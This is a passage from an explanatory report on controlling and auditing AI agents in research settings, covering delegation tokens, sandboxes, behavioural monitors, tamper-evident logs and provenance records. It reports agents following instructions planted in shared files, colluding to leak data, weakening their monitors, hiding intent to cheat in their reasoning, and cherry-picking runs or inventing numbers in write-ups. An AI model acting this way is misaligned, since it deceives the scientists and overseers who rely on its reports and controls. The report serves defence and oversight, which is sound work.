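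*Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains* (Niyikiza, 2026) describes a token for hand-overs such as the one from the film-mapper to the analysis agent. Its holder can make another token with equal or narrower authority without contacting the issuer. In *AgentCap* (2026), a similar research design, the verifier checks each token from the newest back to the original, confirming that its signature is valid, that it grants no more authority than the token it was made from, and that nobody has revoked it. If an administrator revoked the film-mapper's token, the analysis agent's would fail its next check, which closes the five-minute gap that ordinary token exchange can leave.

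Dantuluri and Sundi tested the effect of narrowing a sub-agent's token in 2,000 simulated delegations, in an environment with 8,100 possible actions. A compromised sub-agent could perform all 8,100 with a copied broad token, but an average of 1.5 with a narrowed one. Each check took about 2.6 millionths of a second. The 1.5 is the average size of the sub-tasks in the simulation, so the result shows that the limit held, but a real analysis agent may need far more than one or two permissions. Dantuluri and Sundi work for VotalAI, which sells access controls for agents.

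Access rules only govern requests that pass through the system that enforces them. An agent that can run arbitrary code may find a way around that system, so organisations also restrict the environment it runs in. A sandbox limits the files and system functions available to a program, and a network allowlist blocks connections to any address not on it. Both apply to any code the agent runs, including code in a separate process.

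These restrictions make agents less capable. In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) ran twelve models on 89 programming tasks, first with free access and then under stricter conditions. The strictest condition allowed connections only to listed addresses, let the agent write only in a small area, and removed administrator rights. Every model solved fewer tasks and cost more per task. Claude Sonnet 5's share of tasks solved fell the most, by 18.3 percentage points, and its cost per task rose by 21%. Grok 4.5's share fell by only 7.1 points, but its cost per task rose by 167%.

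Only seven of the 89 tasks were impossible under the strictest rules, so most of the drop in success came from agents that failed to find a permitted route. They typically ran out of time or produced a wrong answer. The agents were not told about the restrictions and discovered them only when something failed. Describing the limits in the agent's instructions might reduce the drop, though Davidovich and colleagues did not test this. Supercomputer users may also be used to much of the drop, because they don't normally have administrator rights. For GPT-5.6 Luna, removing those rights alone accounted for about 15 of the 18 points lost.

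### Two systems built for supercomputers

*Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, November 2026) presents AEGIS, a defence against the hijacked agents that Li had described in July. Zero-trust security keeps checking users and programs even after they are inside a network, and AEGIS extends it to check behaviour as well as identity. Before a job starts, AEGIS receives a profile of which files, network addresses and tools the agent may use, how much data it may move, how long it may run, and whether it may share data with other agents. AEGIS ties this profile to the job's number so that nobody can substitute a more permissive profile.

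A monitor in each machine's operating system then tracks when the agent opens files, reads and writes data, connects to the network and starts programs. Every second, it sends a signed report to a central verifier, which compares the report with the profile. Depending on how serious a violation is, the verifier can have the scheduler slow the job, cut off its access to shared files, suspend it, or end it and cancel its credentials. The verifier also compares agents with one another and raises an alert if one writes to a location and another soon reads from it, because two hijacked agents might be passing data this way.

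In Li's example, if a profile listed only project A, the first attempt to open project B's files would be a violation. The files would still open, because AEGIS detects and contains a violation after it has begun.

Li and colleagues tested the working AEGIS system on one 256-core machine with four kinds of attack: text planted in shared files, text planted by another user's job on the same machine, a compromised tool, and two agents cooperating to leak data. They ran each attack three times, and AEGIS detected all twelve runs within about half a second. By then, the agents had typically sent out between 50 and 519 bytes. An attacker with a fast connection could send much more in half a second.

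The remaining tests were simulations. On the same four attacks, three conventional defences each caught two and a fourth caught none. AEGIS caught all four with an optional list of known injection patterns switched on. Without the list, it missed the compromised-tool attack, so the declared limits alone were not enough. It raised no false alarms in 42 legitimate actions, but with so small a sample, the true rate could be as high as about 7%.

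| What Li and colleagues measured | Added cost | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| Central verifier's processor use, one report a second | About 0.04% | Real machine |
| Opening files, in a program that did nothing else | 24% more time | Real machine |
| Reading files, in a program that did nothing else | 28% more time | Real machine |
| Mixed work with 10 agents | 1.1% | Simulation |
| Mixed work with 500 agents | 4.0% | Simulation |

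The file-handling figures are worst cases, since most programs spend much of their time computing, but they could still matter for jobs that open huge numbers of small files. The researchers acknowledge that their single central verifier is not yet suitable for systems with thousands of machines.

*ASCEND* (Liu, Herath and Petersen, 2026) describes an agent that runs on a researcher's laptop and uses university clusters through the researcher's existing account. The remotely hosted language model holds no credentials. It proposes actions, and software on the laptop carries them out. Before a job reaches the scheduler, a tool on the laptop takes it as a structured form, with separate fields for settings such as processors, time and memory, and rejects the form if it breaks the site's rules.

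The team gave this tool 30 forbidden requests, some disguised, for instance by placing the violation after six megabytes of padding. It rejected 29 and held the other for a person's approval because the 10 node-hours requested exceeded the automatic approval limit of 8. It also rejected 3 of 14 legitimate requests. The tool searches for forbidden words regardless of context, so it blocked a comment, a docstring and a README file that described actions users must not take.

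However, researchers and agents can bypass the tool, because the agent keeps ordinary command-line access under the researcher's account and can submit jobs directly. It did so in all four scientific cases that Liu and colleagues report. The 30 requests therefore tested the form checker, not the agent's overall confinement. In a small comparison, an ordinary coding agent with the same site documentation also prepared valid jobs ten times out of ten, so an agent that has read the rules and tries to follow them may gain little from the checker. An optional checker also offers little protection against a hijacked agent, which is the more important case.

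### Can exploratory research state its limits in advance?

All these mechanisms depend on someone writing down what a task requires, but in research the work is often meant to discover those requirements. Li lists this problem as an open question. *CAPMAS* (2026), a design for delegation between agents, treats deriving perfectly minimal permissions from arbitrary requests as intractable, because no finite list of permissions can cover everything people might ask for in ordinary language.

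Permissions can be useful without being minimal. On Friday the scientist can't predict which positions on the film the agent will measure or which old datasets will prove relevant, but does know where the results should go and roughly how much computing time they are worth. The example policy therefore lets the film-mapper read anything in the shared dataset but restricts where it can write, so it can follow leads without being able to damage another group's files.

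Broad read access exposes an agent to more text that might redirect it, and simply reading confidential data can be harmful, as with project B. An agent also sends much of what it reads to the company that hosts its model, so data can leak over a connection that the laboratory has approved. Broad read access therefore suits data that research groups have agreed to share, and it should not include the scientist's other projects.

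With staged grants, an agent starts with little access and requests more when a later need gives it a reason. The OpenID Foundation (2026) adopted a working draft in June that would let a decision point defer a request and specify what is required for approval. In its example, a company agent tries to make a payment above a set threshold. The agent keeps a reference to the pending request, a manager approves it through the company's usual process, and the decision point evaluates the policy again before any money moves. *Agent libOS* (2026) describes an existing system, Progent, that narrows an agent's permissions automatically but requires approval to widen them. Waiting for approval is difficult at a beamline, where a request made at night may be held until someone is awake while the booked beam time runs out.

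A scientist can cap an agent's node-hours, data volume or jobs per hour without knowing in advance what the jobs will be. But the system has to keep a running total to enforce these caps, and checking each request separately does not provide one. ASCEND checks each job against its threshold but does not yet add jobs together, so ten jobs of 7 node-hours each would all pass under a threshold of 8. Agent libOS checks budgets at each operation and reserves part of the budget before an action with outside effects goes ahead. Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 sources and identified the lack of limits on the combined effect of many permitted actions as one of the two main gaps in current designs.

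The objection is therefore strongest where an agent needs to search widely through confidential data or change shared files in ways nobody foresaw. Budgets help little in these cases, since deleting an irreplaceable file uses almost no computing time. A laboratory can let the agent work on a copy and have someone review the changes before they reach the original, though this requires some extra storage and adds a delay.

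## What must a record of an agent's actions contain?

Access rules limit what can go wrong over a weekend, but someone at the laboratory still has to find out on Monday how two hundred of another group's files came to change. Running the agent again may not show what happened, because a model can respond differently to the same input. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that this difficulty came up at a NIST workshop on AI incidents. Investigators therefore depend heavily on what the laboratory's systems recorded at the time.

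### The fields an investigator needs

*Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) made an early case for activity logs, arguing that they let investigators connect an agent's behaviour to particular choices by its user. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) calls for all of an agent's inputs and outputs, including its instructions and tool results, along with timestamps and identifiers for the session, user and model. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) recommends that incident reports also cover delegation.

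Here is a simplified entry that the harness might write when the film-mapper adds a file on Sunday morning. A fingerprint is a short code computed from a text or file, and it changes if the text or file changes.

```
{
  "entry":      20417,
  "time":       "Sunday 03:12:08",
  "agent":      "spiffe://lab.example/agents/film-mapper",
  "versions":   { "model": "example-model-4.1",
                  "harness": "lab-harness 2.3",
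                  "instructions": "fingerprint of the instructions" },
  "acting_for": "scientist@lab.example",
  "authority":  { "token_id": "tk-7731",
                  "scope": "film-study:add-files",
                  "decision": "allowed, weekend policy, line 2" },
  "tool":       "dataset.add_file",
  "arguments":  { "path": "/shared/film-study/weekend/scan-0412.h5",
                  "content": "fingerprint of the file" },
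  "result":     "saved, 8.4 MB",
  "approval":   "none for this call; scientist approved the
                 weekend policy on Friday at 18:05",
  "task":       { "id": "weekend-film", "parent_entry": 20409 },
  "previous":   "hash of entry 20416",
  "hash":       "hash of this entry"
}
```

| Field | What an investigator can learn from it |
|---|---|
| agent | Which program to suspend or repair |
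| versions | Whether the agent had changed since it last worked properly |
| acting_for | Whose authority the agent was using |
| authority | Which token and which rule permitted the action |
| tool, arguments | Exactly what the agent requested, in enough detail to undo it |
| result | Whether the action succeeded |
| time | How the action fits with events in other systems |
| approval | Whether a person saw this action beforehand or only approved a general policy |
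| task | Which assignment the action belonged to, and which earlier step led to it |

The last two fields, "previous" and "hash", help to detect later changes to the log.

The entry gives the token's identifier but not the token itself, so nobody can copy a working credential from the log. It also records the model and the instructions separately, since the software team might change either one without renaming the agent. A well-designed harness would log the request before it calls the tool and add the result afterwards. If it crashed in between, investigators would at least know what the agent had been trying to do.

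No standard yet prescribes what a record of an agent's actions must contain. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a format with mandatory fields for the agent's identity, the type of action, its outcome and a trust level, but it is an individual draft that no IETF working group has adopted. Another IETF draft, on audit architecture, describes a harder problem, which is that existing logs often capture isolated events, while an audit of agents has to link the user's intent, the delegation, the authorization and the action.

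### Three records of the same event

Investigators can look for evidence in the agent's report of its work, the harness's logs, and the logs of the system the agent acted on. These records differ in who writes them and what the writer can observe.

| Record | What it can contain | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own account | A summary of the work and the agent's stated reasons | The model may leave things out or get them wrong |
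| The harness's log | The messages and tool calls that passed through the harness | It misses actions that bypass the harness |
| The receiving system's log | The requests that reached the system and the changes it made | It contains little about what led to a request |

The Brookhaven experiment shows why the first record is weak. The lead agent confirmed a grid spacing that the instrument was not using. The positions where the instrument measured were enough to reveal the error.

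The dataset server's log is the strongest evidence that the files were overwritten. The server made the change and logged it, and would have done so even if the request had come from a script with its own connection. If the laboratory has set up its accounts properly, the agent also cannot edit that log. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by an executive at the security company Mitiga, recommends that companies keep such logs out of agents' reach and treat an agent's account of its own actions as a claim, partly because agents have weakened their own monitors.

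The server received only a token and a request to replace a file. It did not receive the scientist's original instructions or the conversation in which the agent read another group's notes. Even an accurate server log might not show whether the agent misunderstood its task, followed a planted instruction, or did what the scientist had asked.

The harness's log can supply some of the missing context. If it shows that the agent opened the notes two steps before the first replacement, and that the notes contained an instruction to replace the files, prompt injection becomes a likely explanation. Both logs should contain the token's identifier or some other shared reference so that investigators can match them. Matching by time alone becomes unreliable when several agents work on the same dataset at once.

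*OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) describes a similar limit for gateways, which are programs that sit between agents and the models or tools they call. A gateway can record the traffic that passes through it, but not planning or tools that run locally. Wang's employer, TrueFoundry, sells such a gateway.

### A common vocabulary that is still changing

Harnesses and tool servers come from many makers, so their logs are easier to match if they use the same field names. OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that standardises how programs report their activity to monitoring systems. Its basic record is a span, which describes one operation with a start and an end. Each span can refer to a parent span, and the linked spans form a trace of the whole job.

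For the weekend experiment, a span named `invoke_agent film-mapper` might contain one `chat` span for each call to the model and one `execute_tool` span for each tool. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines fields for the agent's identifier, name and version, the conversation, and any error. It has separate fields for the model the harness requested and the model that replied, which may differ. Wang explains that the MCP conventions also specify how to pass the trace's identifier to the tool server, so that the server's spans can join the same trace.

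These conventions remain unfinished. OpenTelemetry moved them to a separate repository in June 2026 so that the group responsible could work at its own pace (Datadog, 2026). Wang found no official release there by 21 August. In *Tracing LLM Calls with OpenTelemetry*, Holloran (2026) reported on 4 December that everything in the repository still had the status "Development", which means that field names can change. At least one name has already changed. The field that counts text stored in a model provider's cache had `cache_creation` in its name before the move and has `cache_write` in Holloran's example, so a search for the old name would miss entries that use the new one.

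Even when a field's name stays the same, its meaning can differ between providers. Holloran points out that OpenAI's count of input text includes text read from the cache and Anthropic's does not. If a laboratory copied both counts into the same field, an agent that used Anthropic's models might seem to be well within a budget it had exceeded.

OpenTelemetry is meant to help engineers find slow, expensive or faulty operations, and some of its defaults are poor for audits. By default, programs that follow its conventions leave out prompts, replies and the arguments of tool calls, so a trace would show that the film-mapper had used a file tool but not the name of the file. Monitoring systems also often keep only a sample of traces, which is enough to measure typical delays but might omit the trace with the overwritten files. A laboratory could use the OpenTelemetry names in its audit log, but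 it would have to turn off sampling for that log, choose which contents to record, and probably add its own fields for the token and the approval.

### How to detect changes to a log

An administrator, an intruder or an agent with too much access might edit the log after an incident. Cryptography can make the edit detectable, though it cannot prevent it. The method relies on a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short, fixed-length value called a hash. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces a 32-byte hash. Changing one character of the input gives an unrelated hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same one.

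In a hash chain, each entry's hash covers both the entry and the hash before it. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for authorizing and logging agents' actions, also includes a sequence number:

```
h(i) = H( h(i-1), i, e(i) )
```

Here H is the hash function, e(i) is the content of entry i, and h(i) is the hash stored with it. The chain begins with a fixed value, h(0). To check the log, a program starts from h(0) and recomputes every hash in order.

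Suppose somebody edits entry 20,417 to replace the film-mapper's name with another agent's. The recomputed hash no longer matches the stored one. The forger can replace the stored hash too, but the hash for entry 20,418 was computed using the old value, so the mismatch moves there. To hide the edit, the forger has to recompute every later hash.

A forger with full control of the log can rewrite its chain of hashes in seconds. The laboratory therefore has to copy the latest hash regularly to a place the forger cannot alter, such as another organisation's server. A rewritten chain would end in a different hash from the saved one. The saved copy also reveals if the forger has simply deleted the last hundred entries, which leaves a shorter but internally valid chain.

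A hash chain is a slow way to prove one entry to an outsider. Someone who trusts only the final hash of a million-entry log may need to recompute the chain through all the entries that follow the one in question. A Merkle tree avoids this by hashing entries in pairs, then hashing the results in pairs, until a single hash called the root remains. With eight entries it looks like this:

```
                root
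             /        \
           A            B
         /   \        /   \
        C     D      E     F
       / \   / \    / \   / \
      1   2 3   4  5   6 7   8
```

The numbers stand for the hashes of the eight entries. To prove that entry 3 belongs to the log, the operator supplies the entry and the hashes 4, C and B. The verifier hashes entry 3, combines the result with 4 to get D, combines C and D to get A, and combines A and B to get the root. If this root matches the one the verifier already holds, the entry is in the log. A forger would need to find a false entry and a set of hashes that produced the same root, which is infeasible.

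Each additional level doubles the number of entries and adds one hash to the proof. Since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576, a proof for a log of a million entries needs about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. The verifier doesn't need to see any other entry, so the laboratory could show another research group the record of one replaced file and keep the rest of the weekend's records private. *Right to History* (2026) cites a design for tamper-evident logs in which a 3-kilobyte proof was enough for 80 million events.

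A second kind of proof shows that the operator has only added entries to the end of a log. An auditor who saved the root on Friday can check that Monday's log still begins with the same entries. A transparency log combines both proofs with public access, so that many outsiders can save roots and compare them. If two of them hold different roots for logs of the same length, the operator has shown them different histories. Browsers and website owners have relied on this method for years through Certificate Transparency, which records the certificates websites use to prove their identity.

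The underlying techniques are old. *NovaFabric* (2026), a recording system for agents, traces them to Haber and Stornetta's work on time-stamping documents and to later work by Schneier and Kelsey. Schneier and Kelsey's method protected earlier log entries even after an intruder took over the machine that held them.

### Missing and false entries

Neither structure can show that the log contains every action. If the film-mapper deletes a file and the harness writes no entry for it, the log has the same entries, hashes and root as it would have had without the deletion, so no calculation on the log can detect the omission.

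*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) uses this argument in a proof and cites an experiment that illustrates it. The researchers introduced 28 omissions and fabrications into the log a harness kept about itself. A hash chain over that log detected none of them, while a separate log outside the harness exposed all 28. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), another recording system, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals because it can protect only the events that reach it.

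The chain also protects false entries from alteration. If the lead agent at Brookhaven had entered its mistaken grid spacing in a chained log, the chain would have proved only that nobody altered the entry afterwards.

According to *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, investigators can show that an agent exceeded its authority if they have one authenticated action and a complete list of what the agent was allowed to do. Showing that it never exceeded its authority requires independent records that would have captured any violation. A signed, unbroken log therefore does not by itself prove good behaviour.

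The practical remedy is to compare logs that different parties control. If the dataset's server recorded 413 new files and the harness recorded 412 requests to add a file, at least one file has no matching request and needs to be explained. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) warns that when an organisation keeps an append-only log within its own systems, outsiders still have to trust that organisation. The IETF draft *AGTP-LOG* (2026) requires the log's operator to sign each entry so that an agent cannot forge its own trail, but a dishonest operator could still omit entries.

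### Is a model's written reasoning evidence of why it acted?

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer or call a tool. An investigator who wants to know why the agent replaced the files would naturally read this text, but research on reasoning models suggests that it may not reliably show how the model made its decision. TechTarget's *What CISOs need to know about AI audit logs* describes it that way and includes "model reasoning" in its list of things to log.

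Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint pointing to a particular answer (*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, 2025). When the hint changed a model's answer, the researchers checked whether the model's written reasoning acknowledged it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did so in 25% of cases on average, and DeepSeek R1's in 39%. A sentence planted in another group's notes could similarly influence an agent without appearing in its stated reasons.

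Written reasoning can still be valuable. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) studied a model that sometimes cheated on programming tasks, for example by making tests pass without solving the problem. A second model detected the cheating much better when it could read the first model's reasoning than when it saw only the actions. But when the researchers trained the first model to avoid reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat, it learned to hide its intention and kept cheating. So how much the reasoning reveals depends partly on how a company trained the model, which its customers usually cannot check.

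Both studies used models that companies have since replaced, so their percentages may not apply to the agents of late 2026. Interest in the models' reasoning text has continued. According to ExecutiveGov, participants in NIST's May 2026 workshop made "reasoning-layer telemetry" a technical priority, because ordinary network and login monitoring can miss prompt injection and changes in a model's behaviour.

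An agent's reasoning is best used as a lead. If the film-mapper quotes the planted sentence in its reasoning and writes that it will comply, investigators have a strong reason to look at the notes. They learn little if the reasoning never mentions the sentence. A better test, adapted from the method of Chen and colleagues, is to run the agent many times on a copy of the dataset, with and without the sentence, and compare how often it replaces the files. A large difference would be good evidence that the sentence can cause the behaviour, though it could not prove what happened that Sunday. The test is possible only if the harness saved the full inputs and the same version of the model is still available.

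### What records cost and who keeps them

A log that stores every model request in full can take far more space than the messages themselves, because each request repeats the conversation so far. If each of 2,000 steps adds 2 kilobytes and the harness never shortens the conversation, the messages total 4 megabytes, but the full requests total about 4 gigabytes. The harness can avoid nearly all of this duplication by storing each message once and recording which messages each request contained.

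Secrets and personal data are harder to handle. A tool's arguments may include a password, and a prompt may include a patient's history or an unpublished result. Holloran defends OpenTelemetry's decision to leave such content out by default, noting that a company's monitoring vendor probably has looser access controls than the company's own database. An organisation can keep a basic log of who did what that many engineers can read, and store the contents of prompts and tool calls separately under stricter access. For incident reports, *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* suggests providing redacted logs at first, then fuller versions to investigators if the case warrants them.

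*aiAuthZ* allows personal data to be deleted without breaking the hash chain. It computes each entry's hash from a fingerprint of the sensitive content, not from the content itself, so an administrator can later erase the content, keep the fingerprint, and add an entry recording the erasure. However, somebody could recover short, predictable content such as a telephone number by hashing every possibility until one matches. To prevent this, the fingerprint should also include a secret random value that the administrator erases along with the content.

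Old logs cost money to store and create privacy risks, so organisations delete them, sometimes too soon. The TechRadar piece describes 90 days as a typical retention period and compares this with recent incidents in which AI companies' agents reached external systems. OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after one breach, which would have left six days to secure logs kept for 90 days. Google took roughly four months to confirm another, by which time such logs would have been deleted. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* recommends longer retention where incidents are more likely or could be more serious. Some laws also set minimum retention periods.

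When a vendor hosts the agent, the customer may hold only part of the record. The vendor has the conversation and the tool calls, while the customer has the logs of its own login service, databases and cloud accounts. Resellers and cloud providers may hold other parts. The customer can establish what the agent changed but may need the vendor's help to find out why, and the vendor may have reasons to be slow or selective, particularly if its product caused the damage. ExecutiveGov reports that workshop participants wanted contracts to include audit rights, prompt notice of incidents and commitments to provide evidence. A customer would be wise to agree on these terms, including the format and retention period of the logs, before it gives the agent access.

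### NIST's plans for logging guidance

More than 400 people from government, industry, universities and civil society took part in NIST's workshop on 14 May. They asked for common formats for documenting incidents, better preservation of evidence, and ways to trace work that passes through several agents. NIST published the findings in late 2026 as Internal Report 8621, *NIST Workshop on SI Incident Management*.

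MeriTalk reports that NIST will examine how monitoring and logging should change to help organisations detect and investigate AI incidents. This could lead to updates or companion documents for Special Publication (SP) 800-92, NIST's guide to managing logs, published in 2006. The new material would cover events in a model's life cycle, telemetry (data that running systems produce about their own operation), provenance and forensic evidence. NIST also plans to update SP 800-61, its incident response guide, and may revise SP 800-150, on sharing threat information. Separate work could establish common concepts and practices for tracing what AI systems do.

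The report does not settle how much content to keep. Participants wanted investigators to have prompts, outputs and records of tool use, but also wanted to protect the sensitive information in them. NIST has set no deadlines for the planned documents, and its guidance on logs has been slow to change before. Yaniv, Farquhar and Perry (2023) had already commented on a draft revision of the log guide three years earlier, in *Comments on Draft NIST Special Publication 800-92r1*.

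## What must be recorded so that others can check an experiment run by an agent?

Suppose that on Monday the scientist reads in the film-mapper's summary that the film's crystal structure changes 4.2 mm from the left edge. The harness's log lists every tool call of the weekend, with hashes that make later edits detectable. To rely on the 4.2 mm figure, another research group has to know which scans and which version of the fitting code produced it, why the agent measured where it did, and whether earlier analyses gave different answers. The relevant events may all be in the log, among thousands of others, but nothing connects them to the finding in the summary.

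### Discarded runs and misplaced numbers

An agent can easily repeat an analysis many times. If it runs twenty versions and reports only the best one, the result may be due more to luck than to the method, and readers cannot tell. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI in which agents tried to invent a training technique as good as one in a recent paper that their models had never seen. The agents used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, and the best result reached 15% of the human technique's gain.

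The agents' write-ups made the results look better than they were. According to *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026), which summarises Epoch's findings, the agents made many nearly identical training runs, submitted the best result for each dataset, and disclosed this in passing or not at all. Once Epoch removed the selection that fell outside the task's scope, little of the claimed improvement remained. The transcripts show that the agents recognised what they were doing, but the papers left this out.

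Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Automating ML for Science*, asked agents to improve published machine-learning models for scientific data. In a pilot, the agents worked with the original research code and reported their own scores. They inflated the results in 5 of 12 tasks, for example by testing on a favourable part of the data, changing the metric, or writing the outputs directly into the code. For the main experiment, the researchers repaired the tasks and hid the test data. They also had a second agent score the work and a third audit the full record of each run. The auditors flagged no run by any of the four agents tested. Because the researchers changed several things at once, the experiment does not show how much the audit contributed, but auditing agents caught every known case of cheating in the pilot's records.

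Agents can also report numbers that their logs don't support. In *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), nine agents wrote follow-up papers on 15 open problems, nearly all set by scientists with ties to US national laboratories. The instructions required every number to trace to a log entry. An automated judge failed 114 of the 135 papers on integrity, most often because they claimed work that the agent had never done or gave numbers that contradicted the logs.

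Alfaqeeh and colleagues then labelled 256 numerical claims from 18 of these papers by hand. Roughly four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, metric or run. A program that only searched the files for each number would have accepted 87–95% of these misattributed numbers. The failure rate is less certain, because a second automated judge passed twice as many papers in a sample of 30.

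### The W3C provenance model

To catch a misattributed number, a reader needs a recorded link from the number to its source. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), a web standards body, published PROV, a general vocabulary for such links, in 2013. PROV has three core classes. An entity is a thing, usually a piece of data. An activity is a process that uses or produces entities. An agent is whoever or whatever is responsible for an activity, so in PROV the scientist is an agent too.

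The indented list below shows part of the provenance graph for the 4.2 mm claim. The relation names come from PROV and point from a result back to its origins.

```
"The structure changes 4.2 mm from the left edge"   (entity)
  wasGeneratedBy  writing the summary               (activity)
    wasAssociatedWith  film-mapper                  (agent)
    used  boundary table, version 3                 (entity)
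      wasGeneratedBy  analysis run 7                (activity)
        wasAssociatedWith  analysis agent           (agent)
          actedOnBehalfOf  film-mapper              (agent)
            actedOnBehalfOf  scientist              (agent)
        used  fitting code, version 12              (entity)
        used  scans 0388 to 0412                    (entity)
          wasGeneratedBy  measuring the film        (activity)
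```

If somebody later finds a fault in version 12 of the fitting code, a program can follow the graph forwards and list every result that depends on that version. The graph also shows that the boundary is based on 25 scans, which the summary omits.

Analysis runs 1 to 6 are missing from this list. They used the same scans, but the claim does not derive from them, so a reader who traces the claim backwards will not find them. The reader has to look up every run that used the scans, which works only if the harness recorded the abandoned runs too.

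### What PROV-AGENT adds

PROV long predates language-model agents and has no specific classes for prompts or model calls. *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) adds them. It treats an AI agent as one kind of PROV agent, and each tool use and model call as an activity. The prompt, the response, and the model's name, provider and settings are entities. A link called "wasInformedBy" connects each tool use to the model call that led to it. Agent frameworks often record prompts and responses already, but usually apart from the scientific data, whereas PROV-AGENT records them in the same graph.

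The researchers, most of them at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, built this on Flowcept, an open-source system that collects provenance while a workflow runs. A developer adds one line above the code of each MCP tool and routes model calls through a small wrapper. Flowcept then captures the inputs, outputs, prompts and responses automatically. The first version recorded only an agent's name and identifier, although the design allows for software versions.

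The demonstration concerned a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge. Sensors collect data on each printed layer, and a physics model predicts how different settings would affect the layers that follow. An analysis program scores the options, and an agent that calls GPT-4o picks one. Each choice feeds into the next, so one bad decision could affect the rest of the part. The live connection between the sensors and the simulation was still under development, and the team used a workflow that imitated it.

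Souza and colleagues gave five examples of questions that people can answer using the graph. They can, for example, trace a decision back to the original sensor readings, retrieve the prompt and response behind a surprising choice, or follow faulty data through later layers. The demonstration showed that the graph contained these links, but it did not measure how often they would help somebody find an error or how much the recording slowed the work. The response behind a choice may also omit what influenced the model, as any written reasoning can.

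### Giving each claim its own record

A link to some data does not show that the data support the claim. The film-mapper could read the boundary table, copy the wrong row and still leave an accurate provenance graph. *Artifact-Centered Claim-Aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (Yin, Du and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem by making the artifact the unit of audit. An artifact is any object that the research produces or uses, such as a dataset, program, figure or physical sample. Claims are artifacts too, each with its own identifier and links to evidence.

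The proposal, from Argonne's Advanced Photon Source, specifies these minimum fields:

| Record | Minimum fields |
|---|---|
| Artifact, including a claim | Identifier; run; kind; time of creation; location or hash of the content |
| Step that derives one artifact from others | Identifier; type of step; parent artifacts; resulting artifacts; the worker, instrument or person it came from; time |
| Evaluation | Artifact judged; evaluator and its version; score or verdict; time |
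| Evidence for a claim | Claim; piece of evidence; exact place in the evidence; value or rule taken from it; role it plays |
| Selection | Collection; artifact; whether added or removed; rule applied; time |
| Run and stream | Identifiers of both; who started the run; parent run, if any |
| Human or outside intervention | Identifier; who issued it; what it was aimed at; type of instruction; what it changed |

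In one example, a draft paper gives a score of 87.4. The claim's evidence record points to the results of run 7, where a checking program finds 84.7. The program records a failure, along with both values and its own version number. A reviewer can then search for all claims that failed a check or have no evidence, without reading thousands of model calls. The selection records cover abandoned work, because removing a candidate from the set of results creates a separate entry.

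Yin and colleagues proposed a design but did not test it. *Beyond fabrication* gives some idea of how useful such records would be, because it tests a program that checks claims without them. The program matches each number in a paper to the agent's result files, using the surrounding words to decide which result the sentence refers to. Human readers judged 78 of the 85 claims it certified to be traceable. But it certified only about a quarter of the claims it examined, and most of the others were also traceable. A journal that treated every uncertified number as false would therefore reject more traceable claims than untraceable ones.

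If the agent wrote an evidence record along with the claim, the program would not have to guess. The agent might still fill in the record incorrectly, so a person or another system has to check the value against the source.

### Recording why a model chose the path

An agent also decides which data will exist. *AI-Driven Scientific Computing Workflows* (Alnasir, 2026), a review of how AI is changing computational science, proposes recording "decision provenance" whenever a model's output affects what a workflow does next.

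The review lists seven items that scientific interpretation may require. In the weekend experiment, they might explain why the film-mapper neglected the right half of the film:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Model and version | position-chooser 2.1 |
| Exact input | Peak strengths from scans 0001 to 0387 |
| State of the preprocessing | Images without a clear peak count as zero |
| Settings used for the prediction | 25 proposals at a time |
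| Uncertainty or confidence | ±8% on the left half, ±40% on the right |
| Decision rule | Measure where the predicted peak is strongest |
| Resulting action | Next 25 measurements, all on the left half |

An outsider can see from this record that the agent avoided the right half because the rule favoured strong peaks, even though the model had little data on that side. The 4.2 mm boundary may be sound, but the measurements don't support a claim that it is the film's only boundary.

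Alnasir also wants each decision linked to its consequences. The proposal covers more than PROV-AGENT does, because many models that steer experiments are not language models and have no prompts. One example is the statistical software that proposed measurement positions at Brookhaven. A real error at Brookhaven resembled the invented one. The scientist noticed that the measurements had drifted towards one of the film's two packing structures, and the agents traced this to a bias in how the software chose positions.

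### Reconstructing the decisions at Brookhaven

Luthra and colleagues reconstructed their agents' decisions after the experiment from the complete message record, rather than asking the agents to fill in decision records during it. Language models searched the messages for ideas, decisions, findings and corrections, then linked these to one another and to the resulting code edits. A link counted only if at least two of three separate checks by the model confirmed it.

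One reconstructed chain began when the scientist noticed an extra peak in measurement 460. The lead agent passed the question to the analysis agent, whose first script missed the peak. The analysis agent then looked at a plot of the data, saw roughly where the peak was and wrote a second script that located it. The team used that peak to steer the experiment. An archive with only the final script would not show that the idea came from a person looking at a graph.

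Between 59% and 68% of error corrections involved more than one participant in making, catching or fixing the mistake, and between 40% and 55% involved more than one AI agent. So a record kept by any single agent would have missed part of most corrections. About half of all decisions drew on an idea or evidence from another participant.

One of Anthropic's models did most of the labelling for the reconstruction, and the agents being studied also ran on Anthropic's software, which gives reason to question the results. Two OpenAI models and human annotators therefore checked samples. The OpenAI models confirmed 79–94% of the chains and a human annotator confirmed 62–86%, under a rule that rejected a chain if any link or credit was wrong. Among the chains that both OpenAI models confirmed, corrections still mostly involved several participants, and the share of decisions that drew on others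 fell to 37–46%. The general pattern seems reliable, but an investigator who needs to know who made a particular decision should read the original messages.

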